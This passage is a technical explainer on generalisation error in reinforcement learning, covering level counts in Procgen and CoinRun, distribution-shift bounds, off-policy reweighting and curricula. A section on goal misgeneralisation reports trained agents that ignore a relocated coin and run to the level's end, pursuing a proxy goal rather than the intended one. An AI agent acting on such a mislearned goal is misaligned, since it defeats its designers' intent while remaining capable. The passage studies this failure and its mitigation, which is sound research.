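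Wang and colleagues write that the gap roughly decreases as the temperature decreases, but their results show it decreasing as the temperature rises. The error is probably in the wording, since higher temperatures produce smoother policies and the theory predicts a smaller gap for those. The effect is small. From the lowest temperature to the highest, their measure of the trained policy's sensitivity fell by a factor of 67, while the gap fell by 15%, mostly between the two lowest temperatures.

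Larger networks sometimes generalise better than smaller ones. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels of each Procgen game, networks with up to about 16 times as many parameters did significantly better on new levels. The number of parameters is therefore a poor predictor of the sampling component, at least when a larger network also learns the task better.

### Counting levels instead of episodes

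When levels are the sample, the relevant sample size is the number of levels used in training. Suppose a fixed policy, not trained on these levels, plays a million episodes spread evenly over 200 levels. With 95% confidence, we can estimate its average success rate on those 200 levels to within about 0.001, but its success rate across the generator's full distribution of levels only to within 0.096, because we sampled only 200 levels.

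Procgen is an extreme case in which nearly all the sampling error comes from having too few levels. Its transitions are deterministic, so episodes on the same level differ only because of the agent's own random choices.

Cobbe and colleagues published the most detailed figures for CoinRun, which later became one of the Procgen games. Each agent trained for 256 million steps regardless of how many levels it had. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

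| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
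| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The amount of training is the same in every row, so the improvement on new levels comes only from the greater variety of training levels. An agent trained on 100 levels played each one roughly 20,000 times and still failed on a third of new levels.

Neither network's gap follows the 1/√n pattern, under which going from 100 to 4,000 levels would shrink it about sixfold. The larger network's gap shrank eighteenfold, from 32.8 points to 1.8, and the small network's shrank less than threefold, from 32.7 to 11.8. The formula gives only an upper bound on the gap, because changing the training levels also changes the learned policy.

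The number of levels needed varies widely between tasks. In CoinRun, the gap had nearly disappeared at 16,000 levels, but in a game of randomly generated mazes it was still 11.7 points at that number and closed only at about 128,000. Agents needed fewer levels in Zhang and colleagues' mazes. Their convolutional agents earned the maximum of 2.1 in training regardless of the number of training mazes, and on new mazes they averaged −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that about ten random seeds were enough for a simple control task, while a task built on natural images still showed a gap after 10,000.

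Training on very few levels can harm an agent's performance on other levels. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents trained on a single level of a Zelda-like game came close to the maximum score on that level but often scored below a random policy on others. Cobbe and colleagues found something similar when they made Procgen agents play the levels in a fixed order, with any failure ending the episode. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about levels in general.

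Adding randomness within the training levels is no substitute for adding more levels. Zhang and colleagues tested agents that had overfitted to a few mazes in those mazes, either starting them from random positions or replacing some of their actions with the previous action. The agents still scored well, although they did badly in new mazes.

These figures all date from 2018 to 2020. More recent work often compares algorithms on a fixed number of training levels. For instance, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses 200 training levels per Procgen game and an unlimited stream of test levels. Liu and colleagues' house-search experiment varied the number of training homes, but its agents performed only slightly better than an untrained policy, so overfitting may not have been their main limitation.

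### Recognising the training levels

One way to overfit is to work out which level one is in and then follow a routine specific to it. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) is the source of a bound that expresses this idea. In the form given by Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024), in *DRED*, the gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\; I(L;\pi)}$$

where |L| is the number of training levels and D is twice the largest size that the policy's value can take. I(L; π) is the *mutual information* between the level and the policy, which measures how much an observer could learn about the level's identity from the policy's output. It is zero for a policy that behaves in the same way everywhere.

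Garcin and colleagues estimated a related quantity in Procgen agents trained on 200 levels. They trained a linear classifier to identify the current level from one network layer's activity on a single frame. It was right 49% of the time, against 0.5% for a random guess. Across games and ways of choosing training levels, their estimate had a correlation of 0.6 with the generalisation gap. When they steered training away from the most recognisable levels, the classifier's accuracy fell to 19% and the gap was the smallest of any method, but test scores were also the lowest, because making levels hard to recognise had made the agents worse at playing them.

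### Uncertainty about which environment it is

Recognising the level works well in training, where every level is familiar. After training, the agent may meet a new level that only looks familiar. Ghosh and colleagues argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) that this possibility changes what the agent should do, even if its training had no noise and unlimited computing time.

Suppose the delivery robot has trained in 20 buildings with distinctive lobbies. The best policy for those buildings is to recognise the lobby and drive straight to the right office. In a new building whose lobby resembles two of the old ones, the robot would do better to pass by the directory board first. During training that detour only makes the delivery slower, so a policy that maximises training return will leave it out.

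A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the whole state. Ghosh and colleagues treat the identity of the environment as a hidden part of the state, because a finite set of training levels leaves several possibilities open. They call the result an *epistemic POMDP*, "epistemic" meaning that the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. The problem arises even if every individual level is fully visible. The policy to aim for is the one that maximises

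$$\mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M \mid \text{training levels})}\left[\,\text{expected return of } \pi \text{ in } M\,\right]$$

where p gives the probability of each possible environment M in the light of the training levels. Ordinary training maximises the average return over the training levels themselves.

In supervised learning the distinction often makes no difference. Suppose a classifier gets one guess at what a picture shows, and it gives a 60% probability to a shirt and 40% to a coat. Its best guess is "shirt", just as if it were certain. Ghosh and colleagues consider a game in which the agent keeps guessing until it is right. To use invented numbers, suppose each wrong guess loses one point and the episode ends after 20 guesses. A policy that always gives its most probable answer will say "shirt" 20 times in the 40% of cases where the picture shows a coat, so it loses 8 points on average.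 A policy that remembers its first guess and switches to "coat" loses only 0.4 on average. A policy without memory can't switch, but it can choose at random, and if it says "shirt" 55% of the time it loses about 1 point on average. On training pictures, whose labels the agent has learned, always giving the most probable answer loses no points, so neither of the better policies can get a higher training return.

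The problem remains even with near certainty. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal in almost all the environments that remain possible and still do worse on average than acting at random. In the guessing game with ten labels, a limit of 1,000 guesses and 99% confidence in one label, repeating that label loses 10 points on average, while guessing at random loses about 9.

Irpan and Song describe a related problem that training on more levels cannot solve. If friction varies between levels and a robot's observations don't reveal it, no single policy that reacts only to the current observation is optimal on every level. They recommend that benchmark designers ensure a single policy can be optimal on every level, for example by including the friction in the observation or letting the agent use its history. In the cases Ghosh and colleagues consider, such a policy exists, and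 the agent is uncertain only because it has seen too few levels to find it.

The CoinRun scores fit this account, since each additional level rules out some of the possibilities, but they fit memorisation equally well. The effect of random actions is more specific evidence. Cobbe and colleagues tested CoinRun agents that had no memory and found that adding randomness to their actions during training improved their scores on new levels more than any other form of regularisation they tried. A memoryless agent that is unsure of its surroundings should benefit from some randomness, but random actions also expose the agent to more situations during training, which could produce the same improvement.

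## The shift component: how a changed environment changes the risk

Training the delivery robot on every building the generator can produce would remove the sampling component of its generalisation error but leave the shift component, because customers' buildings differ from the generated ones.

Five features of an environment can change between training and use. The mix of levels changes if customers have a larger share of hard buildings than the generator produces. The initial states change if robots start from a loading bay instead of a charging dock. The transitions change if floors are more slippery, the observations change if a glass wall returns no laser echo, and the rewards change if customers care more about speed than the makers assumed.

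These categories overlap. A wet floor is a new transition rule if the generator produces only dry floors, but a change of mix if it produces a few wet ones. The second case is better for a developer, who can measure the risk on wet floors before release.

### A changed mix of levels

In the worked example with 40% hard buildings in use, the shift component was the change in the share of hard buildings times the difference in risk, or 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135. In symbols, with p and q as the shares in training and in use:

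$$R_Q - R_P = (q - p)\,(R_{\text{hard}} - R_{\text{easy}})$$

The formula assumes that customers' hard buildings are no harder than the generator's. If the robot failed on 60% of deliveries in those buildings instead of 50%, the shift component would grow by 0.4 × 10 = 4 points, from 13.5 to 17.5.

*Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026) applies the same identity to supervised forecasting. The models predict whether a stock index will rise or fall the next day, and calm and crisis days replace easy and hard buildings. Poudel trained five types of model on eight-year stretches of ten indices and tested each on the following two years, which gave 84 test periods. For each period, Poudel multiplied the change in the share of crisis days by a measure of how easily a classifier can tell crisis days from calm ones. This product had a rank correlation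 of 0.73 with the size of the shift in risk when the share of crisis days came from the test period, but only 0.08 when Poudel used training data alone.

Neither figure is strong evidence. The study calculates the shift in risk from the error rates on calm and crisis days, weighted by their shares. The product contains the same change in share, so a high correlation is largely built in. The training-only version uses the probability that a crisis begins the next day, which is a poor guide to the share of crisis days over two years. Still, the formula is hard to use in practice because it needs the deployment mix, which training data may not reveal. The robot's makers can estimate that mix by surveying their customers' buildings, but nobody can measure next year's mix of calm and crisis days in advance.

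### The distance between two distributions

Many changes introduce new levels rather than mixing familiar ones in new proportions. Suppose customers place the robot's charging dock half a metre further from the door than it was in training. The robot then starts from new positions that are close to familiar ones, and a useful measure of shift should account for that closeness.

The *Wasserstein distance* does so. Picture each distribution as a pile of sand. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other:

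$$W(\mu, \mu') = \min_{\text{pairings}} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert s - s' \rVert$$

A pairing matches starting states s from the training distribution μ with starting states s′ from the deployment distribution μ′. Moving every dock half a metre further from the door gives a distance of 0.5 metres, as does moving one dock in ten by five metres.

To get from this distance to a bound on risk, we need the risk to be *smooth*, meaning that nearby starting states have similar risks. Suppose moving the start by one metre changes the robot's failure rate by at most L = 4 percentage points. Pair the starting states in the cheapest way. The failure rates within each pair differ by at most L times the distance between the two states, and averaging over all pairs gives

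$$\left|R_Q - R_P\right| \le L \cdot W$$

In both dock examples, the shift component is therefore at most 2 points in either direction. The same argument works for returns, with a smooth value function in place of a smooth failure rate. If the transition rule changes, we can apply the argument to the distribution of the next state at every step and add up the results. Qian and colleagues bound their extrinsic gap with Wasserstein distances of this kind.

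In a single building, the risk can change abruptly with the robot's width. Widening a robot from one centimetre narrower than a gap to one centimetre wider raises its failure rate from 0 to 100%. Averaging over many buildings with different gaps can make the overall risk smooth again, because a slightly wider robot is blocked in only a few more of them.

### How a small change grows during an episode

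How tight the bound is depends on L, which in turn depends on how a small difference changes over the rest of the episode. Wang and colleagues work this out by feeding the same random numbers into the training environment and the changed one, so that each training episode has a counterpart we can compare it with step by step. As in the previous section, ν is the largest factor by which a difference between two states can grow in one step.

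Suppose first that only the starting state changes, by at most ζ. After t steps the two episodes differ by at most ν^t ζ. If the reward changes by at most L_r for each unit of difference in the state, the expected returns differ by at most

$$L_r\,\zeta \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \nu^t$$

Now suppose that the start is the same but the transition rule changes, so that each step lands up to ζ away from where the training rule would have put it. The difference after one step is at most ζ. Every later step multiplies the accumulated difference by up to ν and adds another ζ, which gives ζ(1 + ν + … + ν^(t−1)) after t steps. The bound on the change in return becomes

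$$L_r\,\zeta \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, \frac{\nu^t - 1}{\nu - 1}$$

The table gives the value of each sum without discounting (γ = 1).

| Growth factor ν | Initial state, T = 10 | Transition, T = 10 | Initial state, T = 50 | Transition, T = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 41 | 10 | 410 |
| 1.0 | 11 | 55 | 51 | 1,275 |
| 1.1 | 19 | 75 | 1,281 | 12,303 |

With ν = 0.9, the effect of a different start dies out and its multiplier levels off at 10, but a changed transition rule keeps adding differences throughout the episode. With ν = 1.1, both multipliers grow exponentially. Discounting at 0.99 hardly helps, since it only reduces the growth per step from 1.1 to 1.089. Without discounting, the initial-state multiplier exceeds 10²² for an episode of 512 steps, the limit in the robot experiments, so the bound is vacuous.

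The exponential growth may be an artefact of how the lemmas compute ν. They multiply the environment's sensitivity to actions by the policy's sensitivity to the state, then add the environment's sensitivity to the state, using only the sizes of these quantities. Suppose the robot is slightly off the centre of a corridor and steers back by a tenth of the offset at each step. The offset shrinks to 0.9 of its previous size each time, but the formula gives ν = 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, where the 1 is for the offset that would persist without steering and the 0.1 is for the steering. A robot that steered away from the centre at the same rate would have the same ν. For the robot that corrects itself, the first row of the table is the right one, and the last row overstates the effect of a transition shift over 50 steps by a factor of 30.

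Wang and colleagues tested the two kinds of shift in the artificial linear environment described earlier. They added a random vector of length ζ to either the initial state or the transitions and measured the gap between training and test returns.

| Size of the change, ζ | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, changed initial state | 0.481 | 0.477 | 0.659 | 0.532 |
| Gap, changed transitions | 11 | 451 | 8,260 | 73,300 |

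The initial-state gaps are about as large as the gaps of 0.47 to 0.55 that Wang and colleagues measured with no shift, so nearly all of this row is probably sampling error. A displacement of 1,000 units at the start had no clear effect, which suggests that differences die out quickly in this environment. If so, the transition gaps are large because the change recurs at every step, not because early differences grow exponentially. Wang and colleagues report no results for different episode lengths, so the experiment supports the ranking of the two kinds of shift but doesn't test the predicted growth with the horizon.

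### Changed observations and rewards

A new camera or a repainted wall leaves the physical world alone but may still change what the agent does. Lyu and colleagues analyse this case in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents have two parts, an encoder that condenses each image into a short list of numbers and a policy that chooses an action from that list. Let ϱ be the largest change that a new background or colour makes to the encoder's output. The corresponding term in their bound is

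$$L_{r}\,L_{\pi}\,\varrho \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t$$

where L_π limits how fast the action can change with the encoder's output and L_r now limits how fast the reward can change with the action. Without discounting, the sum at T = 50 is only 51.

It is so small because the proof compares the two sets of actions at the same sequence of states. In use, a different action leads to a different next state. If a poster on the wall makes the robot steer slightly left, the robot soon ends up in a different place. A full analysis would treat the altered action as a small disturbance at every step, like a changed transition rule, and the larger multipliers in the table above would apply. The published term can therefore be too low for tasks in which errors accumulate.

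Lyu and colleagues also compared six existing algorithms on simulated bodies that walk, stand, balance a pole or spin an object. They trained each agent on a plain background, then changed the colours or played videos behind the body, keeping the sequence of states fixed. In most tests, the encoder outputs and actions changed less for algorithms that earlier work had found to generalise well. The change in actions was a better guide to generalisation than the change in encoder outputs. On the standing task with the hardest videos, DrQ, which usually generalises poorly, had a smaller change in its encoder output than the other algorithms but a larger change in its actions. Distances between encoder outputs are also hard to compare across algorithms because each encoder has its own scale. These results rank the six algorithms but don't test the size of the bound.

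A changed reward is simpler to analyse if the agent no longer learns after deployment, because its behaviour stays the same and only the score changes. If the new reward differs from the old one by at most ε at each step, the undiscounted return changes by at most ε(T + 1), since the differences add up but don't compound. For the robot, a change of 0.01 per step over 512 steps changes the return by at most 5.12.

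### Shifts that change the best action

A good test of whether any policy could have coped with a shift is whether a single policy is optimal on every level, which Irpan and Song call the *principle of unchanged optimality*. The size of the shift does not indicate whether such a policy exists. New wall textures in CoinRun satisfy the principle, because the best moment to jump stays the same. A hidden change in friction or gravity violates it for many simulated robots, because they observe only the positions and speeds of their joints at one instant, which are not enough to determine friction or gravity.

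Invented failure rates for the delivery robot illustrate the consequences. Braking late works on dry floors but often causes collisions on wet ones. Braking early is safe on both but causes some deliveries to run out of time.

| Policy | Dry floor | Wet floor | 10% of floors wet (training) | 50% of floors wet (use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always brake late | 0% | 30% | 3% | 15% |
| Always brake early | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
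| Brake early only on wet floors | 0% | 10% | 1% | 5% |

A robot that can't detect a wet floor should learn to brake late, since that gives it the lowest training risk. Training in more buildings with the same share of wet floors wouldn't change this. In use, half the floors are wet, so braking late is worse than braking early, and the shift component is 12 points. A robot that can detect a wet floor has a shift component of 4 points and a lower risk under both distributions. The remedy here is to give the policy better information. Irpan and Song cite Peng and colleagues, who trained a robot policy with memory under varied physics (a form of domain randomisation) and found that its internal state encoded the hidden parameters.

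### The coin that moved

Even when one policy would be optimal both in training and in use, the training reward may not favour it over policies that fail in use. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on 100,000 levels where the only reward came from collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

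Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where the agent keeps its skills but acts as if its goal were different from the one its designers rewarded. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. A 0-or-1 loss counts both as failures, so the shift component alone can't separate them. The distinction matters for safety because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one.

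The sampling component is unlikely to explain the result, since 100,000 levels is far more than Cobbe and colleagues' agents needed to play new CoinRun levels almost as well as their training levels. Going right and going to the coin earn the same reward on every training level, so even with a million more such levels, the agent could not learn which one its designers wanted. Poudel proves a similar limit for forecasting. If the training data contain only calm days, two possible worlds can produce identical data but differ in a crisis, and no number of calm days is enough to tell which one is real.

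Adding training levels with the coin in different places does help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents went for the coin much more often in the test, and higher percentages helped further. The training levels don't need to cover every position the coin may have in use. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

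The amount of variety an agent needs in training depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in a maze game where it was always in the upper right corner, and the agents later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Widening the region where the cheese could appear during training gradually reduced this error, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

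Success rates can hide this kind of failure. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that an agent trained in the usual way collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, used to indicate how often an agent picks up the coin merely by passing through, collected it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, since it ran straight past the coins it missed.

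One training run can produce two different wrong goals. The agents in these experiments consist of a policy and a *critic*, a network that estimates the value of each state and guides the policy's training. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. The critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. The policy had therefore learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall.

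In another maze experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. They chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designers wanted the agents to follow colour or shape, and the training reward was consistent with both.

### When the informative levels are rare

The 2% result raises the question of how rare the informative levels can be before training misses them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical answer. In the paper, a level is *distinguishing* if an agent that perfectly pursues the substitute goal, such as going right, can fall short of the return it should have earned there by more than some amount C. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training distribution and a larger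 share β of the deployment distribution.

Returns here are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and loss is again the shortfall from the best attainable return. A policy that pursues the substitute goal everywhere loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on distinguishing ones, so its training risk is at most α. If training stops once the policy's return is within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, training may stop at this policy. In deployment, the policy can lose more than βC. The earlier formula for a changed mix applies here too. If the policy loses 0.9 on every distinguishing level, and these make up 1% of training and all of deployment, its risk rises from 0.009 to 0.9.

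The theorem shows that such an outcome is possible but does not predict which policy training will find. In CoinRun, an agent that ignored the coin would still pick it up by accident in perhaps half of the altered levels. With 2% of levels altered, ignoring the coin would therefore reduce the training return by only about 1%, but that was evidently enough to change what the agents learned.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a different training objective rules the problem out. The developer looks for the policy with the smallest loss under the worst possible distribution of levels, rather than the highest average return over a fixed distribution. If an agent ignores the coin, an adversary can pick levels where the coin is far from the end, and the agent's loss will be large. If the policy can observe everything about the level, and its worst-case loss is within ε of the smallest achievable,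 then its return is within ε of the best possible under every deployment distribution over the same set of levels. In experiments on small grid worlds, training methods based on this idea were less prone to goal misgeneralisation than training on a fixed random distribution, though they did not always find the policy the theorem describes.

The guarantee holds only if the developer can generate levels that distinguish the two goals and can reward the agent correctly in them. The adversary can move the coin only if the level generator allows it. If no level available before deployment separates the goals, Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that a developer may need other assumptions, and they point to work in which an agent in an unfamiliar situation can ask an expert what to do, at a penalty.

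## Distribution shift that training itself creates

Splitting the error into shift and sampling components assumes that the training distribution stays fixed and that the training average describes the final policy. In practice, the learning procedure often determines which data the agent learns from. The robot's policy determines which corridors it sees, a curriculum may set which buildings it trains in, and a fixed dataset limits it to what someone else tried. All three can cause errors that more data of the same kind won't remove, even if deployment is identical to training.

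### Episodes from earlier policies

Suppose the delivery robot's makers skip the step of rerunning the final policy in the training buildings and simply average the failures in their training log. The log includes the early episodes, when the robot was still hitting walls, so the average is 20% rather than 4%. Deployed risk was 23% in the worked example, so the gap now looks like 3 points instead of 19. Using the log average adds a term for policy drift:

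$$\underbrace{R_P(\pi) - \hat{R}_{\text{log}}}_{-10.5} = \underbrace{\left[R_P(\pi) - \hat{R}(\pi)\right]}_{\text{sampling component: } 5.5} + \underbrace{\left[\hat{R}(\pi) - \hat{R}_{\text{log}}\right]}_{\text{policy drift: } -16}$$

Drift can also make a log understate the final policy's failure rate. Suppose an earlier policy and the final one differ only at one junction, where the earlier policy turned right on 20% of deliveries and the final one turns right on 90%. Deliveries fail 2% of the time on the left route and 10% on the right. A log from the earlier policy has a failure rate of 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%, but the final policy's rate is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.2%.

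A longer log from the earlier policy would only make the 3.6% estimate more precise. Similarly, in the bound that Qian and colleagues derive, the term for policy drift does not shrink as the number of training episodes grows. Rerunning the final policy avoids the problem, but requires a simulator or a willingness to try the policy on real deliveries.

### Reweighting old episodes

*Importance weighting* estimates the new policy's performance from the old policy's episodes. It counts each episode in proportion to how much more or less likely the new policy is to produce it. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, give the standard formula. For n episodes with returns G₁, …, G_n, the estimate is

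$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where the product runs over the steps of episode i. At the junction, a left turn gets a weight of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 and a right turn 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. Applied to failures, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.125 × 2% + 0.2 × 4.5 × 10% = 9.2%, the correct answer.

The formula doesn't require a model of the building. The robot's chance of slipping after a given command doesn't depend on which policy gave the command, so those probabilities cancel in the ratio. For the same reason, the weights correct for a changed policy but not for a changed environment, such as wetter floors at a customer's site.

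The weighted estimate is correct on average but can be far off in any one sample. Among 100 logged deliveries, about 20 took the right-hand route, and about two of those failed. One more failure on that route would raise the estimate by 4.5 points.

Longer episodes make this much worse because the weights multiply. Suppose that at every step the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new one with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The average squared weight is then 1.04 per step, or 1.04^H over an episode of H steps. As a rule of thumb, this is how many old episodes it takes to get as much information as one new episode provides. It is 1.5 for 10 steps, about 7 for 50 steps and about 500 million for 512 steps, the limit in the robot experiments. At 512 steps, a typical episode has a weight of about 0.00003 although the weights average 1, so the correct answer depends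 on rare episodes that a log of realistic size won't contain.

The old policy's probabilities may also be unknown, for instance if human drivers produced the log, and then they have to be estimated. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) bounds the resulting error, and the bound grows exponentially with the horizon. If the estimated probabilities are 1% too low at every step, the weight of a 512-step episode is about 170 times too large.

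Many algorithms are therefore *on-policy*, meaning that they collect a batch of episodes with the current policy, use it to update the policy and then discard it. The most successful of these, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes several updates per batch. It weights each action by its own probability ratio instead of the product of ratios over an episode, and removes the incentive to move that ratio outside a narrow band around 1. This usually keeps the weights close to 1, but PPO does not correct for the change in which states the policy visits.

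### Chance imbalances in an agent's own data

Data can misrepresent a policy even if that policy collected them. A robot that turns left with probability one half may turn left on only four of ten visits to a junction. Hanna and colleagues use "sampling error" to mean that some sequences of states and actions appear more or less often in the data than the policy's probabilities imply. Their term covers less than the sampling component does, because it concerns episodes, and mainly the agent's random choices within them. In the worked example, 3.5 of the sampling component's 5.5 points came from training in only 200 buildings, and they would remain even if the robot's turns in those buildings matched its policy's probabilities exactly.

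Hanna and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the observed frequency of each action instead of its known probability. If left turns always return 20 and right turns 15, a policy that chooses each with probability 0.5 has a true value of 17.5. With four left turns and six right, the plain average is 17. The corrected weights are 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 for left and 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 for right, and the weighted average is exactly 17.5. They report that the method often has a lower mean squared error than using the true probabilities, which is surprising because it replaces a known number with an estimate. The method can't correct for chance in the environment, such as an unusual number of wheel slips, because nobody knows how often those truly occur. It also introduces some bias, which disappears as the data grow if the model used to estimate the frequencies can represent the policy that collected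 the data.

Corrado and Hanna (2023) argue in *On-Policy Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning Without On-Policy Sampling* that such imbalances can also push learning in the wrong direction. In their example, a policy gives equal probability to two actions with advantages of 20 and 15. An action's *advantage* is how much better it is than the policy's average. If the better action is sampled only four times in ten, the estimated update is proportional to 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 15 = −1, so it makes the better action less likely.

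The numbers in this example could be returns but not advantages, because advantages must average to zero under the policy. Subtracting the average of 17.5 gives true advantages of +2.5 and −2.5, and the update then has the right sign whatever the counts. The example therefore overstates how easily a small imbalance in the counts reverses the update. The problem Corrado and Hanna describe is still real if the agent's estimate of the average is poor, and uneven counts can still distort the update when there are more than two actions.

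Another remedy is to prevent the imbalance while collecting the data. If the robot has turned left four times and right five times, it can deliberately turn left on the tenth visit. That choice is off-policy, but the ten choices together match the policy exactly. *Robust On-Policy Sampling for Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced a practical version that raises the probability of under-represented choices. According to Corrado and Hanna, this version needed around 5,000 samples even on simple tasks and worked poorly with continuous actions. Their method works with smaller batches, and they report less sampling error and faster learning on simulated robot tasks. The method can also keep data from earlier policies and choose new actions so that the old and new data together match the current policy, which reduces policy drift without reweighting the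 data.

### Levels chosen by a curriculum

A *curriculum* changes which levels the agent trains on as it learns. *Prioritised level replay* (PLR) scores each level and replays high-scoring levels more often. A common score is the *value loss*, the average difference between the critic's estimate of the return and the return the agent got. PLR draws some levels according to these scores and the rest according to how long ago the agent last played them.

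The levels still come from the developer's generator, but the curriculum changes their proportions. Suppose the delivery robot's curriculum replays hard buildings until they make up half of all training episodes, compared with 10% under the generator alone. The resulting policy fails on 5% of deliveries in the easy training buildings and 10% in the hard ones. The policy in the worked example, trained without a curriculum, failed on 2% and 22% in the same buildings. Leaving aside the error from training on too few buildings, the two policies compare as follows.

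| Share of hard buildings | 10% (generator) | 40% (customers) | 50% (curriculum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without a curriculum | 4% | 10% | 12% |
| Trained with the curriculum | 5.5% | 7% | 7.5% |

The curriculum helps if 40% of customers' buildings are hard, but it does harm if the buildings in deployment resemble the generator's. The replay rule and the robot's own mistakes produced the 50% share, and nobody chose it with customers in mind.

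Garcin and colleagues measure this effect separately from overfitting. Their *GenGap* is the average return on the training levels, each counted equally, minus the average return on held-out levels. If the loss is a fixed maximum minus the return, this is an estimate of the sampling component. Their *ShiftGap* is

$$\text{ShiftGap} = \sum_{i} P_{\text{replay}}(i)\, V_i^{\pi} \;-\; \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{i \in L} V_i^{\pi}$$

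where V_i is the policy's expected return on level i, P_replay is the curriculum's distribution and L is the original set of training levels. It compares returns on the levels the agent practised with returns on the levels the developer supplied. Despite its name, it isn't the shift component, because the deployment distribution does not appear in it. The two gaps add up to the difference between the return under the curriculum and the return on held-out levels.

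The ShiftGap is only meaningful if scores on different levels are comparable, as Garcin and colleagues acknowledge. In the delivery example, the robot's risk on the generator's mix has risen from 4% to 5.5%, but the ShiftGap is −2 points, which suggests an improvement. It is negative only because the replayed buildings are harder.

### When adding levels stopped helping

In Procgen, with 200 training levels per game, prioritising levels by value loss gave an average score of 130 on new levels, with uniform sampling's score set to 100. But in three of the 16 games, it did no better than uniform sampling on new levels and did worse on the training levels. Garcin and colleagues varied the number of training levels in one of these games, Miner.

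Under uniform sampling, more levels reduced the GenGap and raised test scores, as in CoinRun. Under prioritised sampling, the GenGap also fell, but because scores on the training levels dropped while test scores stopped improving. These agents had still learned, since they scored about as well on their own replay distribution as the uniformly trained agents did on the training levels. The ShiftGap closely matched the difference in training-level scores between the two kinds of agent. A developer who watched only the GenGap would have wrongly concluded that the extra levels were working.

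Generating new levels can cause a larger shift, because a simulator can produce many levels unlike any in use. The proposed remedy, *data-regularised environment design* (DRED), starts from a sample of levels that represent the intended task. It trains a generative model on them, creates new levels by interpolating between pairs of originals, and keeps a new level only if the agent has solved it at least once. Training begins with the originals alone, then the share of episodes that may use generated levels rises steadily. The generated levels add variety, which should reduce overfitting, while still resembling the originals.

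Garcin and colleagues tested DRED in small grid mazes where the agent sees only nearby tiles and has to find a hidden goal. Moss is denser near the goal and lava is denser further away, so a good policy follows the moss. The original set had 512 levels and the held-out set had 2,048. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and the results are averages over five training runs.

| Source of training levels | Training levels solved | Held-out levels solved | GenGap | ShiftGap |
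|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals, uniform sampling | 99% | 77% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Originals, PLR | 100% | 79% | 0.24 | −0.07 |
| Random levels (domain randomisation) | 48% | 49% | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Random levels, prioritised replay | 28% | 29% | −0.01 | 0.18 |
| Edited versions of high-scoring levels (ACCEL) | 34% | 36% | −0.02 | 0.66 |
| DRED | 100% | 95% | 0.09 | 0.00 |

The agents trained on random or edited levels had almost no GenGap but still failed on at least half of the held-out levels. They generally did well on the levels their own curricula produced, where moss did not indicate the goal's location. The ShiftGap varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.45 for prioritised random levels, but ACCEL's value of 0.66 is clearly above zero. On mazes nine times larger than those in training, DRED solved 46%, while the best other method in the table solved 16%.

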